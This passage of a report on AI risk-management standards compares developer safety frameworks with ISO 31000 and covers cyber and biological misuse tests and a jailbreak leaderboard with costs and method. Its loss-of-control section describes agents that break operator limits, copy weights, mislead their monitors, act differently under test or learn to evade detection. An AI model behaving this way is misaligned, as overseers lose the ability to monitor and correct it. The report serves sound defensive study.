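5. *Decision.* An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide whether to accept that risk, and they may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development.

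An outsider learns much more from a developer's safety framework than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, including which dangers the company tests for and who makes the decision. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, OpenAI doesn't state what probability of severe harm it would accept.

### The frameworks and ISO 31000, step by step

ISO 31000 is general guidance for any organisation facing any kind of risk. The organisation assigns responsibilities and sets criteria for judging risks. It then identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats those that are too high. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) uses these steps to compare the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with ISO 31000 and related standards.

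Under ISO 31000, top managers are accountable for managing risk, and separate bodies oversee how they do it. The five companies usually name someone responsible, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but some separate managers from overseers more clearly than others. Most are vague about staff and funding. But several provide channels for reporting breaches of the framework or serious incidents, although ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 don't explicitly cover incident reporting. Some also plan for outsiders to test their models, which risk management standards rarely include.

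An organisation following ISO 31000 searches broadly for risks and takes account of the limits of its knowledge. Frontier developers mostly start from a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This directs their effort to severe dangers, but few explain how they would notice one missing from the list. Meta goes further than most, using threat scenarios and workshops with outside experts. Companies also cite red-teaming as a way to discover new risks, but often don't distinguish this from using it to test safeguards.

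To analyze risks, developers rely mainly on tests of the model. Some of their methods are more advanced than those in general standards. Anthropic and Microsoft begin with a limited check and investigate further if it shows warning signs. Google tests models with the kinds of extra tools that later products might include. But Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear how developers turn test results into estimates of likelihood and severity, or how they combine results from different methods.

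ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires a manufacturer that reuses the analysis of a similar device to evaluate systematically how the differences between the devices could lead to hazardous situations. Anthropic and Meta also compare new models with existing ones to decide what testing the new models need, but they don't make clear whether they examine the differences in this way.

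ISO uses "risk evaluation" to mean comparing the estimated risk with the risk criteria, whereas AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. Developers are often more specific than the standards about what to do after the comparison. Meta, for instance, links its thresholds to three options: stop development, do not release, or release. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, calls for evaluating the risk both before and after adding safeguards. Microsoft does this, but few of the other developers distinguish between the two.

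Developers list risk treatments such as misuse filters and staged release, which standards on AI risk rarely mention. ISO 31000 also calls for organizations to explain why they chose each measure, plan how to apply it, and check whether it works. OpenAI outlines how it will select safeguards and judge whether they are sufficient, but most other developers publish little about this. These findings cover only published documents, and the companies may have fuller internal procedures.

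### Capability thresholds and the missing likelihood

The widest gap is in the risk criteria, which in mature industries generally combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, and they seldom connect these to a likelihood or explain why they set them where they did. It is also unclear whether a "High" rating in biology represents the same risk as one in cyber.

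A capability threshold leaves out how many people will try to cause harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives each person who tries to make a biological weapon a 1 in 100 chance of success. If 10 people try each year, one will succeed about every 10 years. If 1,000 people try, about 10 will succeed every year. The capability is the same in both cases, but the risk is 100 times higher in the second. Safeguards that stop 99 in 100 attempts would reduce the rate to one success in 1,000 years in the first case and one in 10 years in the second, so a developer that looks only at capability can't tell whether those safeguards are good enough.

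Developers take this approach for a practical reason: they can test a model but can't count would-be terrorists. A capability threshold is a reasonable substitute if the developer also states its assumptions about attackers and safeguards, so that others can challenge them. Following ISO 31000 wouldn't fill the gap by itself, because that standard also lets organisations choose their own criteria. Aviation and nuclear power have numerical limits because regulators adopted them.

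Many developers also assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. In AI, however, the baseline keeps changing. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10% compared with the one before, every increase looks small, but the total risk grows to about 2.6 times the original.

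Competition can further weaken developers' safety frameworks. In the 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protections. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That may be true, but a framework that lets a company lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker gives the public no fixed limit on risk.

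### Scores on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken from an earlier proposal that adapted practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They work or have worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

Each score is one of seven values from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and a firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher first scored governance and another the remaining areas. Two more then reviewed all the scores. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had for each criterion:

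| Area | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI scored 33% overall, close behind Anthropic, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The companies did relatively well on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where 10 of the 12 scored at least 50%. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models against theft, which it covered in nearly three pages that included named encryption standards.

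None of the 12 companies scored above 10% on identifying unknown kinds of risk, and none defined acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. The frameworks contained almost no measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to get around a model's refusals below 1%. All the companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

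These scores are based on what a company has written down, so a careful company that publishes little can score worse than a careless one that promises a lot. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. A company also gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to flag any risk.

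The ranking also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Some of the researchers in the Stelling study also helped write the proposal behind its criteria, and SaferAI staff took part in the Oxford comparison with ISO 31000, so the two studies aren't independent. The gaps that nearly every company shares don't depend on the weights, so they are more informative than the overall percentages.

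### Unsolved problems, and problems that companies could fix now

A standard can't require a method that nobody has invented. Ziosi and colleagues therefore sorted the open problems of frontier AI risk management into three classes in their February 2026 review:

- *Lack of scientific or technical consensus.* Researchers don't yet agree on the facts or methods.
- *Conflict with established risk management.* For example, under conventional standards an organisation defines the boundaries of its system early on. This is hard when other companies modify a model and build it into their own products.
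- *Poor implementation.* People broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. One example is considering foreseeable misuse, which most organisations still don't do systematically.

Each class calls for different work. The first needs research before anyone can write detailed requirements. In the second, either the standard or the practice has to change. A standards committee could act on the last one now by writing down what good implementation looks like.

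The scores fit this division fairly well. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them without a scientific advance. That may be why the best governance provisions together score 75%, although few companies adopt them. The best provisions on risk analysis and evaluation score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest the necessary methods may not exist yet.

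### Unreasonable confidence, or a first version?

Critics disagree about whether developers should go ahead while those methods are missing. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that companies write as if they understood the risks far better than they do. The essay reviews five frameworks, in versions from March 2025 or earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published it as the three writers' personal views.

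They want developers to estimate the total risk they impose on society and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. A developer would have to ask how likely its staff are to overlook a dangerous capability when they list the threats, to miss it in testing, or to lack a safeguard that works. Suppose it put these chances at 10%, 10% and 20% and treated them as independent. The chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8), or about 35%, which is much more alarming than any of the three figures alone. (The figures are invented, and Collman and colleagues found no framework that provided for such estimates.)

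Critics of these frameworks also object to treating test results as the limit of what a model can do, since someone may later draw out abilities that the tests missed. Where Google DeepMind describes protections for models that pose severe risks, they insert the missing words "we assess to" before "pose", because a dangerous model that passes the tests gets no extra protection.

Another example is persuasion. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it didn't understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that Anthropic should have left persuasion out only if it had estimated the risk to be low. They credit OpenAI's 2023 framework for promising to keep looking for unknown categories of risk, but according to Stelling and colleagues, that commitment has since disappeared.

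In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024), Holden Karnofsky had already made the case for rough, early frameworks. He compared if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", the basic first version that a company releases and then improves. A nuclear risk assessment covers a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core, whereas AI could affect almost anything a human mind can do. The most serious AI harms also have no past cases from which to calculate their frequency. Solid answers might come only after dangerous models exist, and mature risk management could take decades.

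He therefore thinks critics should focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it, and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them. He also warns companies not to confuse this approach with the risk management of mature industries.

The disagreement depends partly on whether the first serious mistake will be survivable. Companies can learn from trial and error if early failures resemble the break-in at Hugging Face, but not if one of them is a pandemic or an irreversible loss of control. Collman and colleagues think an extinction-level disaster is very likely, though they say people who are less worried should also see the frameworks' weaknesses.

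A rough estimate can be useful. Engineers using IEC 61508 work to numerical failure targets for safety functions, even though they generally can't calculate how likely a software mistake is to cause a failure. An auditor couldn't confirm a developer's guess of a 2% risk, but could check that the developer had written down its reasoning and revised the figure after an incident. Karnofsky is right that waiting for well-founded numbers would leave companies with no rules in the meantime. A company could publish a rough framework and a rough estimate together.

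Holden Karnofsky's advice to look at how often companies revise their frameworks has a weakness, because a revision can also remove a safeguard. He also isn't a neutral judge of AI companies, because he has a large financial stake in Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* reports that he later joined the company and that his wife is its president and one of its co-founders.

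### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a test case for how far a company's own rules bind it. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noted that the March 2025 version left out the financial promise.

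Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes the commitment to pause unilaterally. It instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "roadmap" for the company's safety work, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

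Others say they had good reason for that impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said to hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but it doesn't contradict Karnofsky's reading of the text, because Anthropic could have reserved the right to change the policy while its staff presented it as a firm promise.

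Either way, the pledge lasted only as long as Anthropic chose to keep it. A law that fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, such as California's SB-53, would probably not have preserved the pledge, because a company can rewrite a rule before breaking it. A company would need others' agreement to change a formal standard. It could still abandon a voluntary standard, but it could no longer claim to comply, and customers who had asked for a certificate would notice.

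Anthropic explained its decision at length, but Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments in its final version. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

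Anthropic's changelog lists four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026, the latest being 3.4. In April, the company also reported completing two goals on its roadmap, including an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Version 3.2 gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board of directors. According to Anthropic, the trust can now request an external review of a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. These new powers do not cover how much risk Anthropic may accept.

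## How could a standard limit cyber and biological misuse?

A standard on misuse would have to specify which attackers it should stop, the level of capability at which a developer's duties begin, how hard the safeguards must be to get around, and how well the developer must protect the model's weights from theft. Developers now largely decide these things for themselves.

The US government drafted such a document but doesn't seem to have finished it. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, describes voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and reducing risks to public safety and national security. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, released the first draft in July 2024. The second draft, released in January 2025 after comments from more than 70 experts, added an appendix on evaluating models. The comment period ended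 on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the document as in consultation and has no entry after that date.

### Which attackers?

If getting around a model's safeguards took $1,000 and a weekend, that would deter most people acting in anger, but not a ransomware gang that expected to earn a million dollars. A standard that called only for "effective" safeguards would let each developer choose which of these attackers to plan for.

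*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, sketches "safeguard levels" that would show which kinds of attacker a set of protections can stop. Each level would apply to one way of offering the model rather than to the model itself, since a company may use strict filters for the public and looser ones for vetted virologists. It would also account for access controls and monitoring after release, which today's tests mostly omit.

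The GovAI report also recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless questions. Otherwise, a developer could reach a high level by making its model refuse to discuss biology at all. Overblocking does more direct harm in cybersecurity, because people defending a hospital's network need a model to find the same flaws an attacker would look for.

### Measuring cyber capability

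Testers can measure cyber capability fairly directly by giving a model a network to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first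 model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

A standard could turn this into a simple rule, under which a developer's duties begin once a model finishes the range in at least half of its attempts. The rule would need some further details:

- *The number of attempts.* Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with about 31% to 83%. With 25 successes in 50 attempts, the range narrows to about 37% to 63%. This would be affordable, since a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).
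- *The budget.* AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a smaller budget could put the same model below the threshold.
- *The version.* Mythos Preview doubled its completion rate between two versions with the same name. A rule that called for tests only at the launch of a new product would have missed this.

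The range also has no defenders watching for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in, but that how it would do against well-defended ones is uncertain. This uncertainty matters less for setting a threshold, because many clinics and town councils run weakly defended networks, and the ability to take one over without help is a reasonable point at which to demand stronger safeguards.

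A worse problem for a standard is that models outgrow the tests. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's separate set of shorter exercises every time, so those tasks can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. In September 2026, the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra a harder test of 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

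### Measuring biological capability

In biology, researchers have to put people in a laboratory to find out whether a model helps with the dangerous part of making a virus. That part is bench work, such as keeping cells alive and noticing when they look wrong. Giving a model a simulated laboratory and counting the viruses it finishes can't provide an equivalent test.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked through five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The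 participants got safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

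Random assignment makes this much better evidence about uplift than a set of exam questions. Still, so few people finished that the main result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of the rate without AI or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

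After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. A standard could use a result like this. If its threshold were a fivefold increase for novices, the trial would be decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell below it. If the threshold were 1.5-fold, the trial would be inconclusive, because the interval includes values both above and below 1.5.

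The trial is much weaker evidence about current models. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers have since released far stronger models. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off, so refusals probably don't explain the result. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the trial didn't test trained biologists, who can better tell a good answer from a bad one.

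An eight-week trial before every release isn't practical, so a standard could base the threshold on written tests and require occasional trials to check how well the scores reflect the help people actually get. If written tests still overstate how much models help beginners, as they seem to have done in 2025, this threshold would err on the side of caution. The tests might not overstate the help to an experienced biologist, and nobody has repeated the trial with 2026 models to see whether they still do for beginners.

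### How strong must the safeguards be?

Developers and governments have already disagreed over how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and neither side had a document that defined the threshold. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department responded to one by imposing controls that effectively shut down two of Anthropic's models for everyone, according to the network security company F5 (2026). Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow, that every deployed model has such weaknesses, and that this did not justify a recall. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, and Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests.

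The following month, the non-profit FAR.AI published a possible definition, its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) presents the standard with test results for the leading models. A model meets the standard if none of a large family of known or easily discovered jailbreaks can reliably extract usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Meeting the standard doesn't mean that a model is secure. The standard requires only what some developers already do, so a model that fails it lacks defences that some competitors have.

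Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields (radiological and nuclear weapons share one). Half are technical questions whose answers have hardly any innocent use, and half state a harmful aim outright. A program combined 67 known building blocks into 1,000 randomly chosen jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. Each jailbreak then went through up to three rounds for each model and field:

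| Round | Requests in the field | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A jailbreak that passes the last round counts as "universal", since an attacker could reuse it for most questions in that field. A jailbreak that works on only one question doesn't count, so the narrow jailbreak in Anthropic's dispute probably wouldn't have caused a model to fail under this rule.

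Three automatic graders assess whether an answer counts as a success. To count, it must comply with the request, stay on the subject and contain at least half of the harmful details they check for.

The results from July 2026 differ enormously between developers:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
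| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, also known as xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

Sometimes an attacker didn't need a jailbreak. When Timm and colleagues asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times without one, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

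Biology was the exception to the wide spread, since random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. This may be partly because the graders missed a third of the successful biology answers in a sample that people checked. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48, below the 54 needed to count as universal. The errors probably aren't spread so evenly, because the graders also missed 27% of the successful explosives answers and the search still found universal jailbreaks there. The developers also seem to guard biology more closely. When no jailbreak was used, all four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model began to answer, while Google DeepMind's and SpaceXAI's systems blocked none of the cyber requests at that stage.

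### What does a price of $14,000 mean?

Timm and colleagues calculated the average costs in the table by dividing what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. When they found none, they used the 3/*n* bound instead. If 1,000 randomly chosen candidates all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work. An attacker who tries them at random should then expect to test at least 333 before finding one that works. At a hypothetical $10 per test, the search would cost at least $3,300. With the actual costs, the lower bound was about $14,200.

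The $14,200 figure is the same for every model and field in which random search found nothing, although developers charge different prices, so it mostly reflects how many jailbreaks Timm and colleagues tried. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because these are expensive to run on such a scale. Adaptive attacks work best against well-defended models, and $14,200 is not a lower bound on what they would cost.

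The results also depend on the measure used. Timm and colleagues estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find and confirm a single universal jailbreak, counting near-copies of the same trick as less than separate discoveries. For Grok 4.5, the estimate in cyber is $206. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, puts the average cost per jailbreak at only $24. Cyber is Grok's weakest field by one measure and, apart from biology, its strongest by the other. The four models rank in the same order under both measures, so the method is better for comparing developers than for estimating what an attack would cost.

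For a standard on cyber misuse, the main gap in FAR.AI's test is that it scores only the text of chat answers, whereas AISI's range measures what a model does when it can run commands for hours. A developer could pass FAR.AI's test with a model that refuses to explain an attack but carries one out in small, innocent-looking steps. FAR.AI also doesn't check whether the harmful answers are correct or how often a model refuses harmless requests.

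Even with better tests, someone has to decide what cost is high enough. A cost of $14,000 would deter many individuals but hardly any governments. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways to turn safeguard test results into estimates of residual risk. Until those methods are usable, a standard can reasonably require FAR.AI's floor, because two developers have shown it is achievable.

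### Protecting the weights

None of these safeguards helps once an attacker has copied the model. The most common scale for protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who take an easy opportunity |
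| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

The scale lets a standard tie its requirements to a particular attacker, which a management certificate such as ISO/IEC 27001 does not do. A developer with that certificate could be at almost any of the scale's lower levels.

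The 2026 newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a commentator's estimate, not based on an audit, that frontier companies are at roughly SL3. That level of security would not stop an attacker with more resources than a crime syndicate. Some companies have added protections since. OpenAI reports that it has isolated GPT-6 Astra more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), but doesn't claim that these measures meet a particular RAND level.

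Work on the top level has started. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for this level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It concentrates on requirements that a developer has to plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware.

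These long lead times are a problem if duties apply only after a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that finds in March that its model needs SL5 can add a filter by April, but it can't build a new data centre that quickly. For the data centre to be ready in time, a standard would have to require developers to start building based on a forecast, and companies will be reluctant to spend that much on protecting a model they haven't trained yet. Otherwise, developers would have to keep a model that crosses the threshold out of use, and perhaps put off training it, until the data centre is ready.

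### Open-weight models

All of this assumes that the developer keeps the model's weights private. A criminal who finds Claude Fable 5 too hard to jailbreak could instead download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

How much this weakens a standard depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and cautions against applying the result to other fields. Safeguards interfered little with its tests.

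Tests of a newer model, Kimi K3, support this estimate. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, whereas the best closed models finished it in 6 and 7. On average it reached step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did in about half of the cases.

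For open-weight models, a standard would have to test the model as if it had no safeguards and use the threshold to decide whether the weights can be published. Blocking publication would mean losing some benefits, because open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patient data to anyone and make some kinds of safety research possible. The standard would also bind only developers who accept it, and one capable open-weight model from a company that doesn't would be enough to supply every attacker.

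Rules for closed models would still delay attackers. A delay of several months helps in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities for free. The same delay would help less against biological weapons. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that detecting biological threats and developing and deploying countermeasures take longer to scale up. The case for withholding the weights of a model with dangerous biological skills is therefore stronger, although nobody has measured the gap between open and closed models in biology as AISI has in cyber.

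### Does a public threshold help attackers?

A standard's exact threshold for when a model is dangerous gives attackers little help, although they might use it to choose a model. Knowing that duties begin when a model finishes a 32-step range half the time doesn't help anybody attack a network. The test questions and successful jailbreaks are much more sensitive, and FAR.AI withholds them. It removed operational details from the public report and offers the full version to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

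Keeping the questions secret also stops developers from training their models to refuse those 360 requests and little else. But it means outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good, so they have to trust FAR.AI and the experts who reviewed half of them.

Publishing the league table is harder to defend, because it shows attackers that Grok 4.5 costs $58 to break. They could have found this out themselves, since parts of some working jailbreaks came from public forums and code collections. The ranking saves them the effort, but it also lets customers and governments put pressure on the lowest-ranked developers. FAR.AI sent developers the full report before publication, which gave them a chance to fix the weaknesses.

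For decades, software companies have agreed on how researchers report a flaw and how long the company gets to fix it before publication. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that people who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them, and propose a similar system for AI. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has an interest in how companies treat such reports. A standard could require developers to accept reports and respond by a deadline. But because a variation of the same jailbreak may still work on a retrained model, the developer would also have to test variations before anyone published the original.

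## How could a standard guard against loss of control?

Researchers who study misuse can count things such as the steps of a simulated attack or the novices who manage to grow a virus. Researchers have not agreed on a comparable measure for loss of control, or even on what the term covers. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out that some researchers reserve it for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary deviations from intended behaviour. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require developers to address the risk, but Carlucci and colleagues find neither definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight.

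Nobody can yet calculate the probability of loss of control. An analyst of cyber misuse can split an attack into known steps, estimate the chance of each from past attacks, and combine the results. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps, and no past catastrophes from which to estimate their likelihood. Tests of a model's propensity (how inclined it is to misbehave, as opposed to how able) are still too immature to provide these estimates. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a clean result doesn't prove that the model is safe.

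A standard therefore can't yet set a limit such as one loss of control per million hours and require developers to prove they meet it. It could still require particular precautions, or require developers to justify their claim that their precautions are enough.

### Ten practices from three US agencies

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices to guard against control incidents, in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on reducing the risks of AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

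| Stage | Practices | Familiar from cybersecurity | New for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Set up technical controls<br>2. Get staff and procedures ready | Give each agent only the access it needs; hold drills | Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes often; guard against agents copying model weights or running a model unmonitored |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors | Log activity; plant decoys that reveal an intruder | Monitor the agent's reasoning; treat its output as a possible attack on the monitor |
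| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence<br>6. Shut down unwanted activity | Keep logs that nobody can alter; cancel exposed logins | Preserve the model's weights; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Rebuild from trusted copies; repair the flaws | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident; avoid reinforcing the behaviour through training |
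| Report | 8. Work with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Inform the public | Meet legal duties to report | Share near-misses; explain why the agent acted as it did |

The line between familiar and new is approximate. A security team would recognise most of the document, because the agencies based it on NIST's general guidance for cybersecurity incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), and refer throughout to the controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

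Some of the additions are there because developers often monitor an agent with another language model. This monitor reads the agent's output, so the agent could write something that misleads it. The agencies therefore advise operators to test their own monitors by attacking them. After an incident, they want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them, presumably because a model closely related to the agent might share its flaws.

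Most of the recovery steps are familiar, but an incident during a model's training raises a problem that ordinary software doesn't have. If a monitor catches the model breaking out of its test environment and the developer penalises the model each time, the model might learn to stay inside, or it might learn to break out in ways the monitor doesn't catch. Under what the agencies call "training-safe recovery", developers should design their response so that it neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

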